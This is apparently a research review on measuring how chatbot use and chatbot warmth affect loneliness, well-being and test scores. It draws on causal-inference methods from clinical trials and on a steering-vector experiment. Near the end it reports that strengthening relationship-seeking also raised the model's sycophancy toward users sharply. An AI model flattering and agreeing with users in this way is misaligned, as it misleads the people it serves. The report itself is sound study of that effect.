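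One way to avoid this problem is to compare places instead of students. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) uses the drop in ChatGPT activity during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024 to identify areas where many people use it for schoolwork. The study found no meaningful effect, positive or negative, on average high-school test scores. If chatbots lowered a typical user's score by 20 PISA points, heavy educational use should have reduced those averages. But the study covers earlier years than PISA 2025, and an area average could hide opposite effects on light and heavy users.

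### What the press got wrong about weekly users

According to The Star, students who use AI weekly "to help me learn" outperform all their peers, including those who never use it. The OECD chapter instead reports that they perform as well as non-users once socio-economic status is taken into account. They outperform only other users, both those who use AI less often and those who use it more often. The headline of Hong's (2026) Fortune article, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, correctly describes weekly users as performing similarly to non-users.

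Peoples Gazette's *Students who don't use AI for schoolwork getting good grades than peers* (2026) puts the weekly learners' score at around 500, among the highest for any group of AI users. This is compatible with the OECD's account because the article does not rank weekly learners above non-users. The article links the 28-point gap to summarising, whereas The Star links it to drafting.

The OECD reports that students who use AI at least weekly to help them learn slightly outperform non-users if their teachers also have them assess AI-generated information. Among daily users, according to The Star, students who regularly practise this score 13 points higher in science. But advantaged students are more likely to get such lessons, and a note in the OECD chapter says that, on average, the lessons have no association with science scores after adjustment for the socio-economic profile of students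 and schools.

In its press release, the OECD advises using AI and digital tools "with care, for clearly defined purposes, and in moderation". This may be sensible, but the scores do not establish that moderate AI use is best. For three of the four purposes, the students who did not use AI for that purpose scored highest. The chapter compares groups at five frequencies of use, which can reveal a curved relationship, but any curve would still describe differences between students, even if a statistical test confirmed a U shape.

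### Companionship and intensity on Character.AI

Purpose also matters in research on companionship. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Their six-question well-being scale covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. They measured *intensity* by adapting questions from a Facebook-use scale to ask how far chatbots had become part of people's lives and whether they were proud of using them. The intensity score therefore mixes amount of use with attachment and can't be converted into minutes of use.

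About 12% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among intensive users (interaction coefficient −0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.06). In the same model, each additional SD of intensity was associated with 0.30 higher well-being among people with other main purposes. For companionship users, the slope was practically flat (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so the larger difference does not show that companionship does more harm the more people use it.

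The table shows the model's predictions relative to someone of average intensity whose main purpose is not companionship.

| Intensity | Other main purpose | Companionship | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 SD above average | +0.30 | −0.41 | −0.71 |

The difference grows because, among people with other purposes, intensive users report higher well-being, while companionship users report about the same low level however much they use chatbots. The flat slope for companionship users is uncertain because it rests on only about 130 people. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts it between −0.25 and +0.23, so their well-being could fall or rise moderately with heavier use.

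Well-being declines more clearly with self-disclosure. Among companionship users, each SD increase in willingness to confide in the chatbot was associated with about 0.30 lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38). Reverse causation is plausible here, because people in distress have more to confide. In the chat histories participants shared, 60.8% of conversations with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

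The interaction between companionship and intensity also depends on how researchers identify companionship. When Zhang and colleagues instead classified people's own descriptions of their chatbot relationships, 51% of participants counted as companionship users, and the interaction was 0.01. When they used the share of companionship conversations in the chat histories of 237 people, it was −0.13 and not significant. Companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures, but that association varied with intensity only on the original measure.

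These models also fitted only straight lines, so they could not have shown a turning point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with low well-being may be more likely both to seek companionship from a chatbot and to use it intensively.

### The same platform a year later

The year-long follow-up of Character.AI users measured well-being at the start (1,182 people) and at the end (439). Zhang and colleagues could therefore test whether engagement at the start predicted well-being a year later among people who had started with the same well-being. The direct association was −0.03 for intensity, which was not significant (p = 0.51), and similarly small for companionship and self-disclosure.

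The researchers did find significant indirect associations, also of about −0.02 to −0.03, which they calculated by multiplying the strengths of two links. People who were more engaged at the start were more engaged a year later, and people who were more engaged a year later had lower well-being then. Both measures in the second link come from the same questionnaire, so the follow-up can rule out reverse causation from unhappiness already visible at the start, but not from unhappiness that arose during the year.

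The first survey linked intensity to higher well-being, while the follow-up linked sustained intensity to lower well-being. The sign could differ even if the effect of chatbot use never changed, because the two analyses made different comparisons. The first compared users with one another at one time, and happier people may have been more enthusiastic users. The second adjusted for how happy people had been at the start.

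Drop-out is also a problem, because most of the people who took the first survey were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment platform. Each SD of initial well-being lowered the odds of returning by about 27%, and each SD of intensity lowered them by about 37%. The study therefore lost many of the heavy users with high well-being.

Losing these people does not necessarily bias the results, since the models included initial well-being and engagement. It would if returning also depended on what happened later, for instance if heavy users who were thriving lost interest in paid surveys. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's probability of returning and adds a term based on it to the model. This correction depends on assumptions about the unobserved reasons for leaving. Even with no drop-out, the linear models could not have shown that a moderate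 amount of companionship was best.

### Other evidence on loneliness

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots in which usage did not directly predict loneliness. The paper's model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, and the important factors included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use. Usage could still affect loneliness indirectly. If heavy use makes some people's use problematic, and problematic use makes them lonelier, a model that includes both variables will attribute most of that harm to problematic use.

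A coefficient near zero would also be consistent with a reversal, because a straight line fitted to a U-shaped pattern can be flat. The survey is therefore not evidence that the amount of use makes no difference. A single survey also cannot show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it. In addition, this one includes only current companion users. People who found a companion useless, or became uncomfortable with how much they relied on it, may have quit before the survey.

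Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Zhang and colleagues cite their work among studies that associate companion use with worse outcomes, such as greater loneliness and less social contact offline. Unlike a single survey, a long study can help show which change came first. But an overall association between use and loneliness does not locate a turning point, because it could come from a steady rise in loneliness with use or from a rise only among the heaviest users. Changes in people's lives could still affect both their chatbot use and their later loneliness, and in any year-long study, lonelier or more dependent participants may drop out at a different rate from others.

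The main evidence of benefit comes from much shorter studies. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that participants who talked to a companion chatbot over a week felt less lonely after each use than before it. In a separate single-session experiment, the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. The comparison matters because loneliness can ease on its own within minutes, and people who know that a study concerns loneliness may report the improvement they think the researchers expect.

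Reverse causation is a smaller concern in these experiments because the researchers arranged the conversations. Drop-out could still exaggerate the benefit over a week if people who gained nothing left. The week-long study also did not test for a dose-response curve. Relief after each session shows that one more conversation can help for a while, but researchers would have to compare different amounts of daily use to learn whether ten minutes helps more than an hour.

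### Does companionship help now and harm later?

Arranged by duration, the studies of companionship and conversation seem to trace a decline.

| Study | Duration | Who decided on use | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week | Researchers arranged sessions | Less loneliness after each use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Researchers assigned a companion or word games | No significant effect on loneliness |
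| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Researchers set a minimum, participants chose the rest | Heavier users had worse outcomes |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | About 12 months | Participants | Small indirect associations with lower well-being |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Participants | Companion use associated with worse outcomes |

Researchers have less control over who uses the chatbot and how much in the longer studies. A change from benefit to harm down the table could therefore come from the change in design, so it doesn't establish that chatbots help at first and harm later. The four-week trial shows the same contrast within a single study, since the number of minutes participants chose to spend predicted worse outcomes and the assigned conditions did not.

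The studies also measured different outcomes. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness just before and just after a conversation, while Zhang and colleagues asked about life in general, with loneliness as one of six questions. Both results could be true of the same person from the first day. Suppose each conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale for a tenth of the day, and chatbot use also raises their usual level by 1 point a month. After a week, a researcher would see the relief but not the rise of about a quarter of a point. After a year, the person's usual loneliness would be 12 points higher, and each conversation would still temporarily lower it by 10 points.

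In this invented case, neither effect changes sign, but their total can, depending on how one combines them. The relief averages 1 point over the day, so the person breaks even after one month and is worse off from then on. Someone who cares mainly about getting through a bad evening might give the relief more weight. To test for such a break-even point, researchers would need to measure loneliness at random times of day over many months and compare it with that of similar people without the chatbot. Asking about loneliness just after a conversation would overstate the benefit.

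The participants were also at different stages of chatbot use. The week-long study observed people during arranged conversations. To join the Character.AI survey, people had to have used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots. At the start of the follow-up, 49.5% had been using it for more than a year. If a harmful phase usually began in the third week, most of these users would already have been through it, and the follow-up would have compared their later well-being with a starting point that the chatbot had already lowered.

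The first Character.AI survey allows a rough check on whether harm accumulates with length of use. If it did, long-standing users should have reported lower well-being than recent ones. Zhang and colleagues found almost no association between length of use and well-being (0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.08) when they held intensity constant. That adjustment could hide some harm, because people who had used the platform for longer also used it more intensively. But in models without intensity, the association was slightly positive (about 0.05) and not significant.

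This is modest evidence against the idea that companions harm most people who keep using them, but long-standing users are a selected group. Of the 439 people in the follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI within about a year, and the intensive users were more likely to have continued. A survey of current users would make long use look safer than it is if the people who fared worst were among those who quit, or more harmful than it is if heavy users who were becoming isolated found it hardest to stop.

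## Estimating the effect of use that people chose for themselves

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, gave one group placebo pills. Within five years, 15.1% of the men who took at least 80% of their placebos died, compared with 28.2% of those who took fewer. Inert pills could hardly have caused this difference, so the men who took most of their pills must have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

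The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* explains why this comparison, which the project's researchers published in 1980, became famous. Among men assigned to the cholesterol drug clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took it faithfully died, compared with 24.6% of the others. Without the placebo figures, clofibrate would have looked highly effective for anyone who took it. Yet overall mortality was 18.2% in the clofibrate group and 19.4% in the placebo group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial narrowed the gap between men who took the placebo faithfully and those who didn't only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points.

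How much people use a chatbot, like how faithfully they take pills, depends on their health, mood and habits. Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among heavier users in every condition of their ChatGPT trial, but they had no inert chatbot to show how much of the gap came from differences between users. A real effect can still be detected despite such differences. The James Lind Library cites a meta-analysis in which people who faithfully took placebos had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.56), while people who faithfully took harmful drugs had higher odds (2.90).

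In most chatbot datasets, people chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot. Researchers can still learn something about the effect of use with several methods, each of which relies on an assumption about why people used the chatbot as much as they did.

### Reconstructing a curve from the doses people took

Efron and Feldman (1991), in *Compliance as an Explanatory Variable in Clinical Trials*, tried to estimate the effect of each dose of a drug from the amounts that patients chose to take. They used data on 335 men in a trial of cholestyramine, which lowers cholesterol. All the men were prescribed the same dose for an average of 7.3 years, but they took very different shares of it. Cholesterol fell further in men who took more of the drug. It also fell further in men who took more of the placebo, though the trend was weaker.

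Cholestyramine has side effects, so men took less of it than of the placebo. The median man in the drug group took 70% of his assigned dose, while the median man in the placebo group took 89%. Subtracting the placebo trend from the drug trend at the same dose would therefore compare different kinds of pill-takers, so Efron and Feldman matched men by their rank within each group. They assumed that a man in the middle of the drug group would also have been in the middle of the placebo group. Under that assumption, the difference in outcome between the two median men is the effect of 70% of the dose on an average pill-taker. Repeating this at every rank gives an effect for every dose.

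However, each of those effects applies to a different kind of man. The data show what a small dose does for men who take few pills, but not what it would do for men who take nearly all of them. Efron and Feldman concluded that their model could recover only part of the true dose-response curve.

Rubin (2007), in *Dealing with Multivariate Outcomes in Studies for Causal Effects*, criticised the matching by rank because, if a man's placebo-taking fully determines how much of the drug he would take, the data contain only one point on the curve for each kind of man. Jin and Rubin (2008), in *Principal stratification for causal inference with extended partial compliance*, allowed men with the same placebo-taking to take different amounts of the drug and treated those differences as random. This let them draw a whole curve for each kind of man. According to Rubin, 60% of the full dose did less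 for men who would have taken their placebos faithfully, apparently because they were already doing other things to lower their cholesterol.

Goetghebeur and Molenberghs (1996) analyzed the same trial in *Causal Inference in a Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial with Binary Outcome* and assumed that taking more cholestyramine never raises cholesterol. That is reasonable for this drug, but the equivalent assumption about chatbots would rule out a reversal whatever the data showed.

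With fewer assumptions, the conclusions are much less precise. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) divides the men by whether they took the drug, without modelling the dose. It estimates that if everyone took cholestyramine, the share of men whose cholesterol fell by at least 28 units would rise by 39 to 78 percentage points. The width of that range, 39 points, equals the share of the drug group who did not take the drug. Cholestyramine works well enough for the whole range to lie above zero. A chatbot's effect on loneliness is probably much smaller, so a range this wide would almost certainly include both benefit and harm.

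### Comparing randomised groups by predicted use

In a trial that randomly assigns some people a chatbot and others none, researchers can look for a reversal by grouping participants by predicted rather than actual use. They predict each participant's use from information collected before the trial, such as earlier chatbot use, loneliness and free time. Then they compare people with and without the chatbot, separately among predicted light users and predicted heavy users. Assignment cannot have changed the predictions, so the randomised groups remain comparable at each level of predicted use.

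If the chatbot helps predicted light users and harms predicted heavy users, its effect differs in sign between two kinds of people. This conclusion assumes only that the randomisation worked. But the extra minutes may not cause the difference, since predicted heavy users might respond badly to any amount of use.

Poor predictions of use can hide a reversal. Suppose the chatbot benefits light users by 0.20 SD and harms heavy users by 0.30 SD. If 60% of the predicted heavy users are heavy users and the rest are light users, the average effect in the predicted heavy-use band is 0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.4 × 0.20 = −0.10 SD. If only 40% are heavy users, the average effect is zero. Researchers should therefore report how much actual use differed between the predicted-use bands.

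Researchers should also predict each person's use with a model fitted to other participants. Otherwise, predictions for the chatbot group partly reflect those people's own behaviour during the trial, while predictions for the control group do not, and the groups within a band are no longer comparable.

### Comparing people who would use the same amount either way

*Principal stratification* groups people by what they would do under each condition, including the one they did not experience. In a trial of a voice and a text chatbot, one group, or stratum, might be people who would use either version for five minutes a day, and another might be people who would use the text version for five minutes but the voice version for fifteen. Assignment does not change which stratum someone belongs to, so comparing voice and text within a stratum is fair.

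Rubin illustrates the difference between this and ordinary adjustment with an invented farming experiment. A new fertiliser raises every plot's yield by 1 unit and also increases the number of plants on some plots. Adjusting for plant numbers, as the statistician R. A. Fisher had recommended in such cases, means comparing plots that ended up with the same number of plants. This gives an effect of −1, because the fertilised plots with that number were poorer to begin with. Comparing only plots whose plant numbers the fertiliser would not change gives the correct effect of +1.

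The effect of self-chosen use is hard to estimate because researchers observe each person's use under only one condition. Roy and colleagues (2008), in *Principal stratification with predictors of compliance for randomized trials*, note that without further information the data are not enough to determine the effects in some strata or who belongs to them. They propose using characteristics that predict compliance, which can include past behaviour. *Principal Stratification with Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2023) applies the method to a trial that assigned patients 81 or 325 mg of aspirin. The strata were patients who would take the low dose regardless of assignment, those who would take the high dose regardless of assignment, and those who would take the dose they were assigned. The strata differed most clearly in patients' previous aspirin dose, since people tended to stay on the dose they already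 took.

The results can depend heavily on how researchers model the unobserved half of each person's behaviour. Bartolucci and Grilli (2010), in *Likelihood inference for a semi-parametric causal model addressing partial compliance*, reanalysed the cholestyramine data with a different model of how drug-taking and placebo-taking are related. They estimated the reduction in cholesterol as

effect = (−21.9 + 73.4p) × D

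where D is the share of the drug that a man takes and p is the share of the placebo that he would have taken. At 60% of the full dose, the formula gives a reduction of about 31 units for a perfect placebo-taker and 13 for a man who would have taken 60% of his placebos. Bartolucci and Grilli describe their estimates as agreeing well with Jin and Rubin's, yet on this point they contradict Rubin's account, in which faithful placebo-takers gained less.

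Under the formula, the drug's effect reverses sign and becomes harmful for men who would have taken less than 30% of their placebos. Only 12% of the placebo group took so few, and a straight-line model extends a trend into that range whether or not the trend continues there. Bartolucci and Grilli consider their estimates reliable near the median doses, where the reduction was 30 units (95% interval 23 to 39), but too dependent on the model at unusual doses. At one unlikely combination of doses, the interval ran from −11 to 35. Data on the heaviest chatbot users would probably be similarly sparse.

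### Encouraging use at random

Researchers can also leave people free to choose their use and randomise something that influences the choice, such as a daily reminder. The reminder then serves as an *instrument*, a variable that changes use and has no other route to the outcome. The usual estimate is

effect per minute = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in average minutes

where both differences are between people with and without reminders. If reminders add 4 minutes a day and lower loneliness by 0.08 SD, the estimate is −0.02 SD a minute. Nobody compares heavy users with light users, so differences between them cannot bias the result.

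The method requires that reminders affect loneliness only through use. A message such as "your companion misses you" might violate this condition by making people feel guilty even if they never open the app. Reminders must also not reduce anyone's use, an assumption called *monotonicity*. Without it, the estimate can be wrong even when the chatbot helps everyone. Suppose, in an example adapted from *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995), that reminders lead two people to start using a chatbot for every one they annoy into stopping. If those who stop would have benefited twice as much as those who start, the average outcome does not change, and the chatbot appears to have no effect.

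Researchers can partly check monotonicity, the assumption that reminders never reduce anyone's use, by plotting the share of people in each group who use the chatbot for less than each number of minutes. If the assumption holds, the two lines should not cross. They would cross if reminders brought in some new users but drove some heavy users away. Even if the lines don't cross, some people may have cut back.

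#### What the estimate averages

When the effect of a minute depends on how many came before it, the main result of Angrist and Imbens describes what the instrument estimates. Let Yⱼ be a person's outcome at j minutes, and let S₀ and S₁ be the minutes that the person would use without and with the reminder. Then

estimate = Σ wⱼ × average of (Yⱼ − Yⱼ₋₁) among people with S₁ ≥ j > S₀

The term in brackets is the effect of the jth minute. Its weight wⱼ is proportional to the share of people whom the reminder moves from below j minutes to j or more, and the weights add up to 1. A minute therefore has no weight if the reminder moves nobody across it, and someone the reminder moves by ten minutes counts ten times as much as someone it moves by one.

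Angrist and Imbens applied this to the effect of schooling on earnings. American pupils born early in the year could legally leave school with slightly less education. Among men born in the 1920s, those born in the first quarter had 0.18 fewer years of schooling than those born in the fourth and earned 0.9% less, which implies a return of 5.3% a year. For men born in the 1930s, the same method gave 8.9%. The second estimate may be higher because more of its weight fell on college years, which tend to raise earnings more, although the weights in both cohorts were concentrated between 8 and 12 years of schooling.

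When the dose-response curve rises and then falls, changing the weights can change the sign of the estimate. The invented curve from the start of this reference, effect = 0.04d − 0.002d², peaks at 10 minutes a day. Suppose 70% of people use the chatbot for 5 minutes a day and 30% use it for 15. Three reminders all raise the light users to 10 minutes, which improves their well-being by 0.05 SD, but each affects the heavy users differently.

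| Heavy users' minutes after the reminder | Average change in minutes | Average change in well-being (SD) | Estimated effect per minute (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (no change) | +3.5 | +0.035 | +0.010 |
| 19 | +4.7 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| 25 | +6.5 | −0.085 | −0.013 |

In every row, 70% of people benefit from their additional minutes, but the estimate is positive for one reminder, near zero for another and negative for the third. In the last row, heavy users are 30% of the participants but account for 46% of the additional minutes, and each of those minutes harms them four times as much as an additional minute helps a light user.

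*Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) states that, under monotonicity, the estimate has the right sign if the effect has the same sign for everyone. In a study of a possible reversal, it is uncertain whether the effect meets that condition.

The estimate also gives no information about the break-even point unless the instrument moves people to or from zero use. In the table's second row, the heavy users are still slightly better off at 19 minutes than they would be without the chatbot. Reducing use to a yes-or-no variable, such as "more than ten minutes a day", does not solve these problems. *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* (2020) notes that doing so makes the result depend on the chosen threshold and discards information about how much people complied.

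Two encouragements that work at different doses would be more informative. If well-being improves both when a reminder increases use, mainly among light users, and when a suggested break reduces it, mainly among heavy users, the curve probably turns somewhere between those doses. But the encouragements affect different people, so the two groups may instead have different curves. Researchers should report the two estimates separately, because combining several instruments can give some people's effects a negative weight, so that a benefit to them lowers the estimate, according to *Identifying Causal Effects of Discrete, Ordered and Continuous Treatments using Multiple Instrumental Variables* (2023).

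### Weighting by the probability of each dose

With frequent measurements, researchers can adjust for the reasons people use a chatbot more in some weeks than in others. Suppose that after a lonely week 80% of people use it heavily and 20% lightly, and that after an ordinary week the proportions are reversed. *Inverse probability weighting* weights each person by one divided by the probability of the dose they chose. After a lonely week, each heavy user counts 1.25 times and each light user counts 5 times. In the weighted data, lonely weeks are equally common before heavy and light use.

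An ordinary regression could instead control for last week's loneliness, but that would remove any effect of chatbot use that had appeared by then. Weighting avoids this problem, but it still requires data on everything that influences both use and the outcome, and people in similar circumstances must sometimes choose each dose. If nearly everyone who is lonely uses the chatbot heavily, the few lonely people who use it less receive very large weights and can determine the result.

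The Coronary Drug Project provides an unusually good test of adjustment methods because taking placebo pills should have about zero effect on mortality. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed the placebo group with weights based on how each man's health and pill-taking changed during the trial. The difference in mortality between men who took their pills regularly and those who did not was 11.0 percentage points without adjustment, 7.0 after adjusting for baseline characteristics, and 2.5 after weighting (95% interval −2.1 to 7.0).

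Part of the improvement came from measuring the dose better. The 1980 analysis had recorded a missed clinic visit as no pills taken, although men who were about to die were more likely to miss visits. When Murray and Hernán kept that rule, a gap of 7.6 points remained even after weighting. Chatbot logs can cause the same problem when zero minutes means that someone was in hospital or had switched to a rival app.

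Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, then fit dose-response curves to the share of visits at which a man had been taking his pills. A straight line gave implausible risks. Curves with a squared term gave differences between −0.7 and 4.5 points, but even with 2,787 men, the intervals extended at least 8 points in either direction. Estimating a whole curve with weights therefore takes a lot of data, even when the adjustment works.

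A chatbot study could include a similar check by giving the control group a word game and applying the same weights to minutes spent on it. A strong "effect" of those minutes on loneliness would suggest that the weights have not removed all the confounding. The check is less decisive for loneliness than for mortality. Murray and Hernán caution that a placebo may affect outcomes such as pain, and a word game may similarly distract a lonely person.

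*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* includes a check of this kind on pupils in grades 3 to 8, most of whom were probably too young to use ChatGPT for schoolwork, and finds effects close to zero, as expected. The study also finds only small, inconsistent effects among high-school pupils at the top and bottom of the score range. This makes it less likely that gains for some pupils cancelled out losses for others, but does not rule it out, since light users who gained and heavy users who lost could have had similar scores.

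*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a related technique, matching, to study users of Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers estimated from people's Reddit histories how likely each was to be a Replika user. They matched 1,984 users with similar people who had posted about general chatbots, about voice assistants, or about no AI at all. They then compared changes in language from the year before a person's first post in a Replika forum to the year after. Signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose among Replika users relative to all three groups.

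Other results depended on the comparison group. In the matched comparison, anxious language was 20% less common among Replika users than among people who posted about voice assistants, but about 10% more common than among people who posted about no AI, a difference that was not significant. The study also treats Replika use as yes or no, so it cannot show a dose-response curve. Neither matching on earlier posts nor comparing changes can correct for an event such as a bereavement, which could lead someone to Replika and would probably make them write more about loneliness that year anyway.

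### Comparing a person's own heavier and lighter weeks

Comparing people with themselves over time removes every constant difference between them, such as personality or a long-standing illness. Researchers ask whether people are lonelier than usual in weeks when they use the chatbot more than usual. Orben and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their year-to-year analysis of adolescents' social media use.

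*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* describes a study of AI and grades by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2025) that compares students with themselves across courses instead of weeks. The study used records from an Israeli university before and after ChatGPT's release. Grades rose by about 1 point out of 100 in courses where AI could help most, and by 2.5 points among weaker students. Students who did better in those courses did not do better in later courses where AI was less useful, so they had probably not learned more. The study compares courses by how useful AI was in them, not by how much each student used it.

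Circumstances that change from week to week, such as an argument with a partner, remain a problem. One warning sign is a link between this week's loneliness and next week's use, after accounting for this week's use. Later use cannot have caused earlier loneliness, so such a link suggests that loneliness drives use or that something else drives both.

Weekly comparisons also miss slow effects. If each conversation brings relief but months of use raise someone's usual loneliness, comparing their heavier and lighter weeks could show only the relief.

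Even a curve estimated entirely from changes within people may not describe any individual. Suppose light users vary between 0 and 10 minutes a day and feel better in their heavier weeks, while heavy users vary between 30 and 60 and feel worse in theirs. A model with minutes, minutes squared and a separate baseline for each person will produce an inverted U. But no one's use falls on both sides of the peak, and the two groups may respond differently. To support the claim that individuals have a turning point, researchers need people whose use falls on both sides of it, and should show that the curve still turns when they analyse only those people.

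| Method | Main assumption | What it can say about a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by rank, as Efron and Feldman did | People would hold the same rank for use in either group | Gives an effect at each dose, but for a different kind of person each time |
| Comparing randomised groups by predicted use | Predictions rely only on data from before assignment | Can show opposite effects on likely light and heavy users, but not that minutes cause the difference |
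| Principal stratification | The model correctly links a person's use under the two conditions | Can show opposite effects in different strata, least reliably at unusual doses |
| Random encouragement | Encouragement works only through use and reduces nobody's use | One instrument gives an average slope that can hide a reversal; two that act at different doses can suggest one |
| Weighting by the probability of each dose | The data include everything that affects both use and outcome | Can estimate a turning point, and a break-even point if similar people sometimes use nothing |
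| Comparing a person's own weeks | Nothing else that matters changes along with use, and effects do not carry over | Can show a short-term turning point for people whose use ranges across it |

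## Assigning the strength of a chatbot feature at random

Estimating the effect of self-chosen use requires assumptions about why people chose it. Researchers who control the chatbot can avoid those assumptions by assigning doses at random, as in dose-finding drug trials. The closest equivalent in chatbot research is the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, who randomised the strength of relationship-seeking and had everyone talk to the chatbot for about the same time each day. Their results can therefore help show how warm a chatbot should be, but not how long people should use it.

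### Setting the dose with a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ, the multiplier, is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ strengthens the trait, and a negative one pushes the model towards the opposite trait. Since λ can be any number, researchers can space the doses as closely as they like.

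The simplest way to find v is to have the model produce some replies that show the trait and others that don't, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes this method. Kirk and colleagues instead trained their vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, which yielded about 16,000 examples after filtering and splitting long conversations into turns.

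At each training step, the method either adds the vector (d = +1) or subtracts it (d = −1), at random, and calculates how far this shifts the model towards the relationship-seeking reply:

m(d) = log[P_d(seeking) ÷ P₀(seeking)] − log[P_d(avoiding) ÷ P₀(avoiding)]

P₀ is the probability that the unmodified model assigns to a reply, and P_d is the probability after d × v is added. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, m(+1) is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Training adjusts v to increase the average of log σ(0.1 × d × m(d)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The average rises when adding the vector makes m positive and when subtracting it makes m negative. Because the vector is trained in both directions, λ = −1 should produce a reserved, formal chatbot and not just a malfunctioning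 warm one.

The researchers trained candidate vectors at nine layers of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B and tried multipliers from −20 to +20. Output stayed reasonably coherent only between about −2 and +2. They chose the vector at layer 31 because it best combined control over the trait with coherent text.

### Checking that participants received the dose

Doubling λ doubles what researchers add to the activations, but it may not double the warmth users notice. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak steered a smaller Llama model towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours grew stronger at first and then faded as the strength increased, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. In a trial that used such a range, the highest setting would give people less of the trait than a middle one, and less coherent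 and relevant replies. Liking would then peak at a middle setting even if people enjoyed every increase in warmth.

To guard against this, Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 people before the main trials. Each person read three prepared conversations, one each from the unsteered model, a version with a negative multiplier and a version with a positive multiplier. They then chatted freely with a version at one of seven strengths between −1.5 and +1.5. After each conversation they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on six scales of relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three scales of coherence. Between −1 and +1, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and coherence showed no significant linear trend. The researchers had seen signs of degradation at ±1.5, so they excluded those strengths from this analysis and from the trials.

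A flat linear trend in the coherence ratings does not rule out poor text at +1 as a reason people liked that version less, because the line would also be flat if coherence fell equally at both ends of the range. But Kirk and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed a bend, and they describe the loss of coherence as minimal. In a separate automated evaluation, the steered model scored only about 0.2 points lower on coherence, on a ten-point scale, than two prompted commercial models. Its scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests also stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's at steering strengths between −1 and +1.

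As a side effect, the model's sycophancy score, which measures how readily it agrees with and flatters users, rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants at higher strengths therefore got both more warmth and more agreement, and it is impossible to tell from the trial which of the two they responded to.

Users can see little difference between chatbot versions that researchers consider very different. In the pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants tried three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, and any of the three could come across as friendly or even empathetic. The version designed to lack empathy got higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction than the empathetic one. If a full trial of such versions found no effect, empathy might make no difference, or the groups might have received nearly the same dose.

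Perceived strength can also depend on who the users are. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied a chatbot's design characteristics and its conversational sociability, each at a low and a high level. Raising one increased ratings of how "humanlike" the chatbot was by 0.20 or 0.18 points, depending on which was raised, and raising both increased them by 0.39, so the effects were roughly additive. But the size of the combined effect differed between countries, so a dose calibrated in one country may be weaker or stronger in another. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the calibration sample and the trial samples from the same pool of UK adults.

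### The design of the two trials

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, in a sample that matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomised three things:

- the strength of relationship-seeking: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1
- the topic: emotional and personal matters, or UK policy debates in which the chatbot argued for one side
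- memory: whether the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations

This gives 20 combinations with about 100 people in each, but pooling across the other two factors allows comparisons of strength between groups of about 400. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and completed mental health and loneliness scales at the beginning and end.

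Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ detectably between conditions. Far more people left the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues before the analysis. Because session length was fixed, a warm chatbot had little opportunity to affect people by keeping them talking longer, so the analysis didn't need to adjust for conversation time.

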